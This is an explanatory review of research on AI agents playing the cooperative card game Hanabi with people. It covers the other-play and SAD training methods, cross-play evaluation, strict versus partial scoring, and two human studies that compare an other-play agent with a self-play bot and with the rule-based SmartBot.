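# Human-AI Hanabi experiments with other-play, off-belief learning and human-regularized agents

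## How Hanabi works and how a partner is tested

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. Players hold their cards facing outward, so each player sees every hand except their own. They build shared stacks of cards and may tell each other about the hidden cards only through a limited number of hints. The game won the Spiel des Jahres, the main German board-game prize, in 2013.

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed Hanabi as a benchmark for artificial agents and released software for training them. They argued that in chess or two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a worst-case result against any opponent. Hanabi offers no such guarantee, because the value of one player's strategy depends on how the teammate plays. Researchers have since used the game to study whether an agent can cooperate with a person it has never met,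 and which training methods make that easier.

### The two-player rules

The deck has 50 cards in five colours: red, green, blue, yellow and white. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. In the two-player game each player holds five cards. The team starts with eight hint tokens and three lives, and tries to build one stack per colour in order from 1 to 5. Players alternate, and on each turn a player does one of three things:

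- Hint. The player spends a token, names a colour or a rank, and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches. At least one card must match.
- Discard. The player throws away a card, draws another and regains a token. A team that still has all eight tokens may not discard.
- Play. The player puts down a card, possibly without knowing what it is. If it comes next in its colour's stack, the team gains a point. If not, the card goes to the discard pile and the team loses a life. Either way the player draws a replacement, and a 5 that completes a stack also earns back a token.

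The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the players lose their third life, or when each player has taken one last turn after someone draws the final card. The maximum score is 25 points, though some shuffles make it impossible to reach.

There are too few hints to describe every card in full. Bard and colleagues counted at most 29 in a game, made up of eight at the start, up to 17 from discards and four from finished stacks. A perfect game needs 25 successful plays, and knowing both the colour and the rank of a card usually takes two hints. One hint can apply to several cards at once, but a good team still has to infer more from it than the colour or rank it names.

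### One hint about a green card

Suppose Ana and Ben are a few turns into a game. The green stack is at 1 and the other four are empty. Ben's cards are, in order, a white 5, a red 3, a yellow 4, a green 2 and a blue 4. Ana can see his cards, but he can't. She hints "green" and points to his fourth card.

Taken literally, the hint means that Ben's fourth card is green and his other four are not. If he sees no green card besides the 1 on the stack, his card could be any of the nine others: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only a 2 can go on the stack next. This is *grounded information*, which is what the rules and the visible cards establish without any guess about why the partner acted. If Ben played the card at once on grounded information alone, he would lose a life seven times in nine.

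Now suppose both players follow the rule "a hinted card is playable". Ben concludes that his card is the green 2 and plays it. Such a rule is a *convention*, a shared understanding that gives an action a meaning beyond its literal content. Here it makes a risky play safe. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, examined games between copies of a trained agent that had come to follow this rule. When the agent played a card straight after a colour hint about it, the chance of failure, taking hints literally, averaged 41.1%, but 0.8% of the plays failed.

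If only Ana follows the convention, Ben notes that his fourth card is green but does something else with his turn. The team has used a hint token, and the green 2 stays in his hand, perhaps until he discards it. The damage is worse if only Ben follows the convention. Suppose his fourth card is the green 5 instead, and Ana names its colour, intending to name its number later. Ben plays the card, and the team loses a life and the only green 5, so the green stack can never pass 4.

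### Which conventions a stranger could share

Hanabi's rules treat all colours alike, so renaming them throughout, on the cards, in the hints and on the stacks, would leave the game unchanged. Such a relabelling is a *symmetry*. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) defines a symmetry as a one-to-one mapping of states, actions and observations onto themselves that leaves every transition probability, reward and observation probability unchanged. For Hanabi, the paper uses the 120 permutations of the five colours. Ranks do not qualify, since the stacks run upward from 1 and the deck holds more 1s than 5s.

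The definition extends to strategies. Let π(a | τ) be the probability that a player takes action a after history τ. Relabelling the colours with a permutation φ turns π into a strategy that takes action φ(a) after history φ(τ) with probability π(a | τ). A convention respects the symmetry if every such permutation leaves it unchanged.

Ana and Ben might have learned the code "green means discard your first card". This could work well between them, but another pair could just as easily have given that meaning to blue, and if Ben came from that pair, he would misread Ana's hint. Trained agents do invent codes like this. One agent that Hu and colleagues studied hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from a separate training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". In the example hand, if Ben wrongly applied the discard code, he would throw away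 the only white 5.

Unlike codes tied to particular colours, "any colour hint means play your fifth card" works however the colours are relabelled. It is still arbitrary, because nothing about the game favours the fifth card over the second. If Ben followed it here, he would play his blue 4 onto an empty stack. Hu and colleagues found this code in an agent trained with *other-play*, a method that randomly relabels the colours separately for each copy of the agent. Removing every code tied to particular colours therefore does not make an agent's habits understandable to a new partner.

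The convention "a hinted card is playable" also stays the same under any permutation, and a newcomer might work it out. Ben can reason that tokens are scarce, that Ana sees his card and knows he does not, and that she would have little reason to mention it unless he could play it now. Bard and colleagues say that complete beginners signal playable cards in their first game and confidently play cards that a hint has only partly identified, though they offer this as an observation and concede that it is hard to quantify.

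Some conventions are easier to work out than others. A colour hint could just as sensibly mean "keep this card", and a player's own sense of what is natural is a poor guide to what a partner will understand. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), language models played a small game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a lamp to tell the other which it is. Gemini 3 Pro, the signaller, chose "light on" to mean the cat, but GPT-5.2, the receiver, took it to mean the dog and called that the "natural" convention. The signaller could have taken a penalty to reveal the animal outright, which was the best choice with no prior agreement. If two capable reasoners can each find the opposite code obvious, a designer cannot establish by reflection alone that strangers will understand an agent, and has to test the agent with them.

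### Copies, strangers, people and imitations

*Zero-shot coordination* means playing well with an unfamiliar partner without practice games or prior agreement. Much of the technical literature uses the term more narrowly, for partners whose designers trained them separately but agreed on the training method. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "ad-hoc teamplay" for partners who may have learned in any way. People belong in this wider group because they have not run the agent's training algorithm, so success under the narrow definition does not guarantee success with them.

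In *self-play* an agent trains or plays with a copy of itself. The score measures only how well the agent plays with a partner that shares all its conventions. Bard and colleagues took ten agents from independent runs of one learning algorithm, which they call ACHA. Each agent averaged 20 points or more with its own copy. When the agents were paired with one another, the averages fell sharply, and some agents scored close to zero with every other agent. SmartBot, a hand-written player that tracks what is publicly known about each player's cards, averages 22.99 points with its copy. When paired with an ACHA agent it crashed, because its program assumes that partners never make certain moves. After simple repairs, the pair scored zero.

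Those mixed pairings are *cross-play*, in which an agent plays with agents it did not train with. If J(A, B) is the average score when agent A takes the first seat and agent B the second, the pair's cross-play score is ½[J(A, B) + J(B, A)]. Researchers average this over many pairs and compare it with the average self-play score. According to *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026), a large gap is a sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions from training. Fukushima and Puphal criticize the whole approach because a drop in score shows that a convention existed, but not what it was or where in the game it mattered.

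Most published cross-play is *same-method*, which pairs agents from separate runs of one algorithm. Hu and colleagues call it a "cheap proxy" for play with people, reasoning that agents which cannot coordinate with other runs of their own method are unlikely to coordinate with a human. Success in this test is weaker evidence than failure, because separate runs can agree simply because the method always settles on the same habit. Bard and colleagues saw this in Rainbow, another learning algorithm, whose runs all converged on nearly the same strategy, with rank hints typically marking the newest card as playable. A Rainbow agent would therefore do well with other Rainbow agents, but it too failed with the ACHA agents. *Between-method* cross-play, which pairs agents from different algorithms, exposes that kind of agreement.

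A narrower concern about same-method tests is that the runs usually share the same code and differ only in random seed, whereas real strangers would write their own code. Wolski and colleagues varied the implementation of other-play in the cooperative game Yokai and kept the 11 versions that played competently. Partners from different versions averaged 4.85 points, against 4.89 for partners from the same version. This is reassuring about other-play in Yokai, but they did not run the comparison in Hanabi or with other training methods.

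Testing an agent with people directly measures how well it plays with them, and it is the only one of these tests that can also record whether a person liked the partner. It is slow and expensive. Bard and colleagues mention difficulty recruiting players, fatigue over long sessions, and online players' habit of abandoning a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the recorded results. Results also depend on who takes part, since experienced players often use conventions learned from a written guide.

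People are harder partners for an agent than copies of itself. They range from newcomers to players with hundreds of hours of experience, and they make obvious mistakes. Both the range of skill and the mistakes can lead to positions the agent never saw in training, where its moves may be arbitrarily bad. People also adapt during the game. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that a person who decides their partner is making no sense may abandon their usual way of playing or quit.

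A *human proxy* is a model trained to imitate human players and stand in for them in tests. Dizdarević and colleagues built theirs for two-player games from 101,096 games recorded on the site hanab.live. They first trained a network to predict the moves people made, which is called *behavioural cloning*, and then improved it through self-play with a penalty for departing from those predictions. Each agent under test plays 1,000 games with the proxies, far more than volunteers could be expected to play in most studies, and other researchers can repeat the test exactly. A good result shows that an agent fits the conventions the proxies learned from one community of players. The proxies respond to what happens in a game but, unlike a person, do not learn from their partner or lose patience. The researchers checked the proxies against recorded human moves and left checking them against live players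 to future work.

### Two ways to score a lost game

Suppose Ana and Ben have reached 5 on the red stack, 4 on green, 4 on white, 3 on blue and 2 on yellow, for a total of 18 points. They have one life left. Ben plays a card he thinks is the yellow 3, but it is a yellow 1, so they lose their last life and the game ends. Players call this *bombing out*. The team keeps its 18 points under *partial scoring* but gets zero under *strict scoring*. If Ben had discarded the card instead and the team had added no more points before the deck ran out, the score would have been 18 under both rules.

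The scoring rule also changes how much a gamble is worth. If Ben loses the last life under partial scoring, the team loses only the points it could still have earned. Under strict scoring it also loses the 18 it already has, so strict scoring favours a cautious partner over a bold one with the same average stack.

Strict and partial scoring often give similar results when an agent plays with copies of itself, because partners who understand each other seldom lose three lives. When the partners are strangers, the choice of scoring rule can reverse a comparison. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) scored 2,040 recorded games between people and three hand-written agents, 57.4% of which ended in bombing out. These games averaged 12.1 points under partial scoring and 7.2 under strict, while 4,900 simulated games among rule-based agents averaged 11.7 and 10.7. The games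 with people were therefore 3.5 points behind under strict scoring and 0.4 ahead under partial scoring, though the 0.4-point difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

Bard and colleagues adopted strict scoring, which follows the game's published rules, although much of the earlier research had let teams keep their points. In the 2020 other-play experiment, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues used partial scoring, which they thought fairer to partners who had never met. Hu and colleagues used strict scoring in the 2022 experiments, and caution in that paper that the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

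## Other-play and its first test with people

Self-play gives an agent no reason to avoid private codes. In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed other-play to discourage codes that depend on particular colours. They measured how well agents trained this way play with one another, then asked 20 people to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent.

### The two training objectives

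Let π₁ and π₂ be the strategies of the two players, and let J(π₁, π₂) be their average score together. Self-play training searches for the pair π = (π₁, π₂) with the highest score:

max over π of J(π₁, π₂)

In Hanabi, many different pairs come close to the maximum score, including pairs whose colour codes are incompatible with each other, and which one a training run finds is a matter of chance. The objective does not penalise this incompatibility because it never matches a player from one pair with a player from another.

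Other-play changes the partner:

max over π of E_φ[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here φ is a relabelling drawn uniformly at random from all the game's symmetries, φ(π₂) is the partner's strategy translated into the new labels, and E_φ is the average over the draws. If π₁ relies on its partner using green in one way, most draws will give it a partner that uses green differently. To get a high average, a strategy has to work with all the relabelled versions of its partner.

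The formula relabels only one player, but the result is the same as relabelling both independently. Applying the same φ₁ to both players leaves the score unchanged, because the game is symmetric:

J(π₁, φ₂(π₂)) = J(φ₁(π₁), φ₁(φ₂(π₂)))

If φ₂ is equally likely to be any relabelling, then so is φ₂ followed by φ₁. The other-play score is therefore the average score two players would get if each privately drew their own labels at random. Two designers are in this position if they have agreed on a training method but have no shared names for the interchangeable parts of the game.

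Hu and colleagues used this to argue that other-play is the best method for such designers to agree on. If one of them uses it, the other cannot gain by choosing something else, and no other stable pair of choices gives a higher average. Their proof assumes that the other-play objective has a single best strategy, but a later analysis found that some games have several.

### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a small game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. When every lever has a payoff of 1.0, the strangers can only guess, so they average 0.1.

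Now suppose one lever pays 0.9 and the other nine still pay 1.0. Self-play settles on one of the nine, because two copies of the same agent can always match there and earn 1.0 instead of 0.9. But agents from separate training runs may settle on different levers. If each picks one of the nine at random, two such agents match with probability 1/9 and average about 0.11.

Under other-play, a relabelling can swap any of the nine equal levers with one another. It cannot move the 0.9 lever, since no other lever has the same payoff. An agent that always pulls the third lever will therefore find its relabelled partner on the same lever one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever finds its partner there every time. Mixing the two plans does not help. If the players choose the 0.9 lever with probabilities p and q, and otherwise pick evenly among the nine, they average

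0.9pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/9

which is highest at p = q = 1. Other-play gives up a tenth of a point to gain a choice that a stranger using the same method will also make. Hu and colleagues trained agents on this game with 30 random seeds. The self-play agents earned 1.0 with their training partners and failed with one another, while the other-play agents earned 0.9 in both cases.

The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the partner reasons the same way. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) compares other-play with an agent trained to do as well as possible with a population of self-play agents. That agent would pick at random among the nine levers that pay 1.0, because its partners never pull the 0.9 lever. An other-play agent would earn nothing with those partners.

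People may also have information that the theory leaves out. Real levers have positions, and two people might both think of pulling the leftmost. Game theorists call an option that stands out like this a focal point. Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude such cues and assume that the players share only the structure of the game. Two people who learned Hanabi from the same friends share more than that, so an agent that is ideal for partners who share only the structure may not be ideal for them.

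### Separate colours for each player

To apply other-play to Hanabi, Hu and colleagues have each copy of the agent independently draw one of the 120 colour permutations at the start of every training game and keep it until the game ends.

Suppose Ana and Ben are two such copies. Ana's permutation makes green cards look blue to her, and Ben's makes them look red to him. To point out Ben's green 2, Ana hints "blue". The software converts this into a hint about the real green cards, and Ben receives it as "red". The software converts the cards and stacks in the same way, so each player sees a consistent, ordinary game.

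If Ana has learned that "blue" means "discard your first card", her message now usually fails, because Ben is equally likely to receive it as any of the five colours. The convention "a hinted card is playable" still works, because the hint picks out the same card whatever Ben calls its colour.

Ranks keep their names for both players, so they are more dependable signals than colours. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the other-play agents communicate mostly through rank hints. If the red stack is at 2 and the partner draws the red 3, for example, the agent hints "3" and the partner plays the card without knowing its colour. Cui and colleagues permuted the colours for only one of the two players, which is equivalent by the argument above.

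A preference for rank hints is a convention that a partner may not share. Cui and colleagues also trained an agent to prefer colour hints by giving it a small extra reward for them early in training. Their other-play agents averaged 21.77 points with one another but only 4.05 with this colour-hinting agent. Relabelling the colours cannot resolve this mismatch, because the rule "a card hinted by colour is playable" stays the same under relabelling, as does the equivalent rule for ranks.

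That pairing is an extreme case. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, paired an other-play agent with a varied pool of agents built by other methods. The other-play agent averaged 16.4 points, compared with 23.0 in same-method cross-play. That was still the highest between-method average among the eight agents they later tested with people.

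### SAD and its auxiliary task

Other-play changes the games an agent trains on and must be combined with a learning algorithm. Hu and colleagues used the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), from Hu and Foerster (2019), *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. At the time, SAD had the best two-player self-play score of any learned Hanabi agent.

SAD deals with a side effect of learning by trial and error. During training an agent must sometimes move at random to find out whether an unfamiliar action is any good. Its partner cannot tell these moves from deliberate ones. Suppose the agent picks at random among |U| actions with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. When the partner sees action u, its belief in each possible history τ of the game should become proportional to

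[ (1 − ε) · 1{u*(τ) = u} + ε/|U| ] · B(τ)

B(τ) is the partner's belief before the move, and u*(τ) is the action the agent would rate best after history τ. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Without random moves, the partner could rule out every history in which u was not the agent's best action. The term ε/|U| keeps all those histories possible, so the partner learns less from the move.

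In SAD, each agent therefore chooses two actions per turn during training. It plays the first, which may be random. The second is the action it rates best, which its partner receives as an extra input. After training, the agents stop exploring, so the two actions are identical and the partner can read the second from the move itself, without extra communication.

This helps agents attach meanings to each other's moves, but it doesn't favor meanings that an unfamiliar partner would understand. The best two-player SAD agent averaged 24.01 points when paired with a copy of itself, against 22.73 for the best ACHA agent in the original Hanabi benchmark.

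Hu and Foerster also tried an *auxiliary task*, which the network learns alongside the game. For each card in its own hand, the agent predicts whether the card is playable, discardable or of unknown status. Training penalizes wrong predictions in addition to the usual learning signal. They intended this to help the agent decode its partner's moves. The task raised the best two-player average slightly, to 24.08, but lowered scores in games with three to five players.

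### How the agents did with one another

For the other-play study, Hu and colleagues trained agents with SAD alone, with SAD and other-play (SAD+OP), with SAD and the auxiliary task (SAD+AUX), and with all three (SAD+AUX+OP). They trained 12 agents of each type, using four network designs with three random seeds each. Each pair of agents of the same type played 10,000 games. The table gives average scores with standard errors.

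| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAD | 23.97 ± 0.04 | 2.52 ± 0.34 | 3.02 ± 0.39 |
| SAD+OP | 23.93 ± 0.02 | 15.32 ± 0.65 | 18.28 ± 0.36 |
| SAD+AUX | 24.09 ± 0.03 | 17.65 ± 0.69 | 21.09 ± 0.18 |
| SAD+AUX+OP | 24.06 ± 0.02 | 22.07 ± 0.11 | 22.49 ± 0.18 |

The four types barely differ in self-play, but adding other-play to SAD raises the cross-play score by 12.8 points. Adding the auxiliary task instead raises it by 15.1 points, which is most of the difference between SAD and the best combination, even though the task involves no relabelling. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on grounded information and confident predictions, which separate runs are more likely to share than private codes.

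The last column, which leaves out the worst agent of each type, shows how much a single agent can affect these averages. Each agent takes part in 22 of the 132 ordered pairings. The two SAD+AUX averages imply that the excluded agent scored only about half a point with the other eleven. The worst SAD+OP agent did about as badly, whereas the worst SAD+AUX+OP agent still averaged about 20. Adding other-play to the auxiliary task raises the average by 4.4 points when all 12 agents are included, but by only 1.4 when the worst of each type is left out. Much of the gain therefore comes from SAD+AUX+OP having no run as bad as the worst SAD+AUX run, and 12 runs are too few to establish how often such runs occur.

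The standard errors are probably too small as well. Wolski and colleagues point out that valid confidence intervals require independent pairings, which pairing every agent with every other does not provide. They use each seed in only one pairing per implementation, so that a few weak agents cannot lower a large share of the results.

### When other-play has several best answers

Other-play without the auxiliary task still leaves a gap of 8.6 points between self-play and cross-play. Hu and colleagues found that their simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with each other, while more complicated ones learned different strategies and scored lower in cross-play. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the other-play objective itself may be the cause, because it can have several best strategies that do not work together.

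Their example is a lever game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain a point if they pull the same lever and lose one if they do not. They can only guess in the first round, after which each sees what the other did. If they match, they can sensibly both repeat that lever in the second round or both switch. Either plan always works when both players follow it. Random relabelling does not favour one plan over the other, because each player's labels stay the same for the whole game.

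Treutlein and colleagues proved that both plans, repeating and switching after a match, maximize a general version of the other-play objective that also treats the two players as interchangeable. After a mismatch the players guess again, so they earn an average of half a point per game if both follow the same plan. If one repeats and the other switches, they lose an average of half a point, because they always miss in the second round after matching in the first. In the researchers' experiments, agents from separate other-play runs learned incompatible plans.

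Designers could avoid this by agreeing on a tie-breaking rule. Treutlein and colleagues tested a rule that uses a fixed random function to give each candidate strategy a number, then keeps the strategy with the highest number. It brought cross-play close to the best possible level in their small games. They still reject it as a solution to zero-shot coordination, because the designers must agree on an arbitrary rule in advance, which the problem is meant to rule out. They did not run experiments in Hanabi, so their explanation of the gap there is a conjecture, though it fits the variety of strategies that Hu and colleagues saw in the larger networks.

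### What the hints meant

To work out the agents' conventions, Hu and colleagues recorded 1,000 self-play games for each of several agents and counted how often each hint led the partner to play or discard each card. For each type of training, they examined the agent with the best average cross-play score and the partner it did worst with.

The two agents that disagreed over the fifth colour were the plain SAD pair. Other-play eliminated such codes. The best SAD+OP agent used a colour hint either to tell its partner to save a card or to make a later rank hint more precise. Hu and colleagues played with this agent themselves and say that experienced players do not usually use colour hints this way, but that the meaning is easy to grasp. The agent's worst partner took every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

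Suppose Ana follows the first of these SAD+OP codes and hints "green" so that Ben will keep his green 5. If Ben follows the second, he will play his fifth card instead. More generally, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) state in *Off-Belief Learning* that other-play stops agents from forming conventions by breaking symmetries, but that some arbitrary conventions break no symmetry.

### Twenty people from a board-game club

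The human test in the 2020 study involved 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot. Hu and colleagues told them nothing about the bots' strategies or training, and alternated which bot came first so that practice would not favour either.

The other-play bot was the SAD+AUX+OP agent with the best cross-play average. The self-play bot was one of the agents that Hu and Foerster had released online, which Hu and colleagues also selected by cross-play. It averaged 23.99 points with a copy of itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed.

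Because some shuffles are much harder than others, two different people played each deck, one with each bot. This gave 40 games on 20 decks. Teams kept their points if they lost all their lives.

| Result with people | Other-play bot | Self-play bot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average score | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Standard error | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Games that ended in bombing out | 45% | 85% |
| Decks with the higher score | 15 | 3 |

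The remaining two decks were ties. The other-play bot's average was 6.6 points higher, and its teams bombed out in 9 of 20 games rather than 17. Under strict scoring, all of those games would have scored zero.

Hu and colleagues tested the deck results with a one-sided binomial test and obtained p = 0.004. This matches a calculation that leaves out the ties. If each bot were equally likely to win a deck, a bot named in advance would win at least 15 of the 18 untied decks about 0.4% of the time.

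The calculation treats the decks as independent, but each person contributed to two comparisons, once with each bot. The exact p-value is therefore unreliable, though the error does not necessarily favour other-play. A strong player who scores well with any partner would raise the other-play bot's score on one deck and the self-play bot's score on another. A player whose habits suited the other-play bot and clashed with the self-play bot would be a bigger problem, because both comparisons would then favour other-play. Members of one club may well share such habits.

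Even so, the 6.6-point difference is large. If the games were independent, its standard error would be about 1.7 points, and chance is a poor explanation for a difference of nearly four standard errors. The result is good evidence that these players scored more with this other-play bot than with this self-play bot.

### Did other-play cause the difference?

The two bots differed in more than random relabelling. Hu and Foerster had trained the self-play bot for an earlier project. Hu and colleagues trained the other-play bot with twice as much computing hardware for generating games, tried four network designs and kept the best of 12 agents. They do not specify whether the self-play bot had learned the auxiliary task. If it had not, the bots in the human test also differed in that respect, and in cross-play the auxiliary task alone made a larger difference than other-play alone.

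Hu and colleagues had a closer control available, since they had already trained 12 SAD+AUX agents with the same code and the same four designs but without relabelling. If people had played with the best of those, a difference in scores would have been much easier to attribute to other-play. The test would still have compared only two individual agents. Because other-play runs can end with very different conventions, results from one carefully selected agent cannot establish how a typical one would do with people.

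The self-play bot's results also weaken the case for using cross-play to predict performance with people. People averaged 9.15 with the bot, even though its average of 20.99 with agents from other seeds was high enough to expect a reasonably adaptable partner. The true drop is probably larger, because the games with people used the more generous scoring rule. The SAD+AUX+OP agents averaged 22.07 with one another across different network designs, only about one point above the self-play bot's cross-play average, yet the two bots' scores with people differed by 6.6 points.

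Another experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests how this can happen. They trained two separate populations of four agents, in which each agent learned by playing with the others in its population. Agents from different populations averaged about 20 points together, but their colour codes differed greatly and broke the colour symmetry, and Hu and colleagues found the agents hard to play with. The agents had seldom used colour hints with one another, so the disagreement had little effect on their scores. A human partner who gives many colour hints would encounter it much more often.

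Hu and colleagues call a high cross-play score a necessary condition for playing well with people. Their results are compatible with that but show that it is not sufficient. The agents' average score is a poor indicator of trouble if the situations that cause it are rare in their own games.

Other-play agents also outscored SAD agents when paired with an imitation of human players, but this comparison has a similar weakness to the human test. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues paired agents with a network trained by behavioural cloning on recorded human games. Under strict scoring, SAD agents averaged 0.83 points with this partner and other-play agents averaged 8.55. The other-play agents had also learned the auxiliary task and used a different network, while the SAD agents came from the plain version that averaged 2.52 in cross-play. The comparison therefore does not isolate the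 effect of relabelling.

It is also hard to judge whether 15.75 is a good score for a team that includes a person, because the club members did not play the same decks with one another to provide a human baseline. Hu and colleagues mention a hand-written agent from 2017, designed for human partners, that averaged around 15 points with people. The participants and decks were different, so comparing the two averages does not show which agent is better. The scores do suggest that other-play, without any human data, had brought a learned agent to roughly the level of an agent whose designer had built in assumptions about how people play.

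Hu and colleagues call their findings with people "preliminary". They say the results do not imply that other-play will work whenever an agent has to cooperate with a person, and that it is not a "silver bullet" for zero-shot coordination. Their experiment recorded scores but not what the players thought of the bots. Siu and colleagues later described the other-play agent as strong in AI-only play but poorly rated by people.

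## Whether players prefer an other-play partner to a rule-based one

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 participants play with an other-play agent and with the rule-based agent SmartBot, and recorded both scores and the participants' opinions of their partners. The researchers detected no difference in score, but the participants clearly preferred SmartBot.

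### How SmartBot chooses a move

Arthur O'Dwyer wrote SmartBot as one of a series of Hanabi bots. The simpler bots hint about playable cards, warn about valuable ones and draw inferences from hints. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists SmartBot among the best bots that use human conventions.

SmartBot combines the public knowledge it tracks with what it sees from its own seat. Bard and colleagues explain that this lets it safely play or discard a card before its partner realises it knows enough to do so, which saves the partner a hint.

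Suppose Ana is playing with SmartBot, the blue stack is at 1 and the other four are at 2. SmartBot knows only that one of its cards is a 3. Playing a blue 3 would lose a life, and playing any other 3 would score a point. One of the two blue 3s is in the discard pile, and SmartBot can see the other in Ana's hand, so it knows its own 3 is another colour and plays it. Ana can't see her own blue 3, so she might have used a hint token to tell SmartBot the card's colour first.

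That play needs no convention, but SmartBot also interprets its partner's moves by assuming that the partner follows SmartBot's own policy. With a different kind of partner, it can form false beliefs or even rule out every possible identity for a card. In theory, this makes it poorly suited to playing with strangers.

### Why other-play looked like the better partner

Siu and colleagues picked the strongest agents of each kind at the time. SmartBot had the highest self-play score of any rule-based agent, though the researchers found no earlier test of it with people or unfamiliar agents. The other-play agent was the SAD+AUX+OP type from the first human test, and Hengyuan Hu supplied the model. It had the best published cross-play score, and its training objective was meant for unfamiliar partners. The researchers expected people to score higher with it than with SmartBot and to prefer it.

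Ross Allen, one of the researchers, explains the prediction in an MIT Lincoln Laboratory news article. If agents that had never played together could play well together, people who knew the game should do well with them too, and people generally like what they do well at. The prediction therefore depends on two independent assumptions, that success in cross-play carries over to play with people and that people like partners they score well with.

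Little earlier work had examined how people perceive Hanabi partners. In *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI Teams*, Liang, Proft and colleagues (2019) compared an agent whose hints carried implied meanings with one that hinted only to reduce uncertainty. People were more likely to mistake the first agent for a human. Siu and colleagues describe this as the study's only significant survey result.

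### Three games with each partner

After an introduction to the rules and a practice game, each participant played three games with one agent and three with the other. The study was single-blind, so participants did not know which agent they had. The researchers varied which agent came first. Sessions ran over video conference for about 1.5 to 2.5 hours. Each participant received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer received another $50.

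Participants rated their agreement with "I am experienced in Hanabi" from 1 to 7. The researchers classified the 19 who chose 6 or 7 as experts and the other 10 as novices, although the novices could include people who chose 5, which is above the middle of the scale.

After each game, participants rated 12 statements about the agent, the team and their own play. After all six games, they compared the two agents on eight questions.

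Because one person's six games are not independent, Siu and colleagues analysed the scores and post-game ratings with mixed-effects models, which give each participant their own baseline. They estimated the effects of the agent, the player's experience, the block (first or second set of three games) and the game's position within the block. The models also included interactions, for example to test whether the difference between the agents changed with experience.

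### What the score result leaves open

In the model, neither agent (t = 0.374, p = 0.709) nor experience (t = 1.228, p = 0.221) had a significant effect on score. Scores were higher in the second block (coefficient 5.282, p = 0.009). They also tended to rise within a block, though this trend was just short of significance (coefficient 2.957, p = 0.061). Siu and colleagues attribute both to players adapting over time. Because players always had a new partner in the second block, the gain between blocks must come mostly from general practice with the game, the interface or artificial partners, rather than from getting to know one agent.

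A p-value of 0.709 means that if the agents were equal, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 71% of the time. The result is compatible both with equality and with a real difference that the study was too small to detect. To show that two agents are practically equal, researchers have to decide the largest difference they would consider negligible, then show that the plausible range of differences lies within that limit.

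Siu and colleagues do not report such a range for the agent effect, but their estimate of the block effect gives a rough idea of the precision. Its coefficient of 5.282 with a t of 2.636 implies a standard error of about 2.0 points. Agent and block both divide a player's six games into two sets of three, so the agent effect may have been estimated about as precisely. If so, its 95% interval would extend roughly four points in each direction, and an advantage of three points for either agent could easily have gone undetected.

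The participants also played different shuffles, which added noise. Siu and colleagues let the decks vary so that the games would cover more situations. In their results, they say only that the data do not support the claim that the other-play agent underperformed. Elsewhere they write that it performed "no worse" and that the teams achieved similar scores, which is more than the test can establish.

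Individual players often scored much higher with one agent than with the other. The largest gap was 57 points over three games, or 19 points per game, in SmartBot's favour. The next four largest gaps all favoured the other-play agent.

### How the players rated the agents

The final survey asked players to compare the two partners directly on a seven-point scale. Siu and colleagues tested whether the average answer to each question differed from the neutral midpoint, correcting for multiple tests. They report a corrected p below 0.05 for every question except the one on workload, but don't give separate statistics for each question.

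The table compares those answers with the closest statement from the post-game surveys, for which the paper does give individual statistics. "Agent × experience" means that the difference between the agents depended on the player's experience. The t values are absolute values.

| Final question | Result | Closest post-game statement | Significant effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which did you prefer? | SmartBot | I feel comfortable playing with this agent | Agent: t = 3.302, p = 0.001; agent × experience: t = 3.561, p < 0.0001 |
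| Which did you trust more? | SmartBot | I do not trust the agent | None for agent or experience |
| Which did you understand more? | SmartBot | I understand the agent's intentions | Agent × experience: t = 2.273, p = 0.024 |
| Which understood you better? | SmartBot | The agent does not understand my intentions | Experience: t = 2.098, p = 0.037; agent × experience: t = 3.166, p = 0.002 |
| Which was more reliable? | SmartBot | The agent is not a reliable teammate | Experience: t = 3.159, p = 0.002 |
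| Which was the better player? | SmartBot | The agent is playing poorly | Experience: t = 4.044, p < 0.0001 |
| Which understood the game better? | SmartBot | No close match | – |
| Which caused more mental workload? | Split | No close match | – |

Ratings of teamwork also depended on the agent (p = 0.011) and on the interaction between agent and experience (p = 0.003). For "the team is playing well", only the interaction was significant (p = 0.039).

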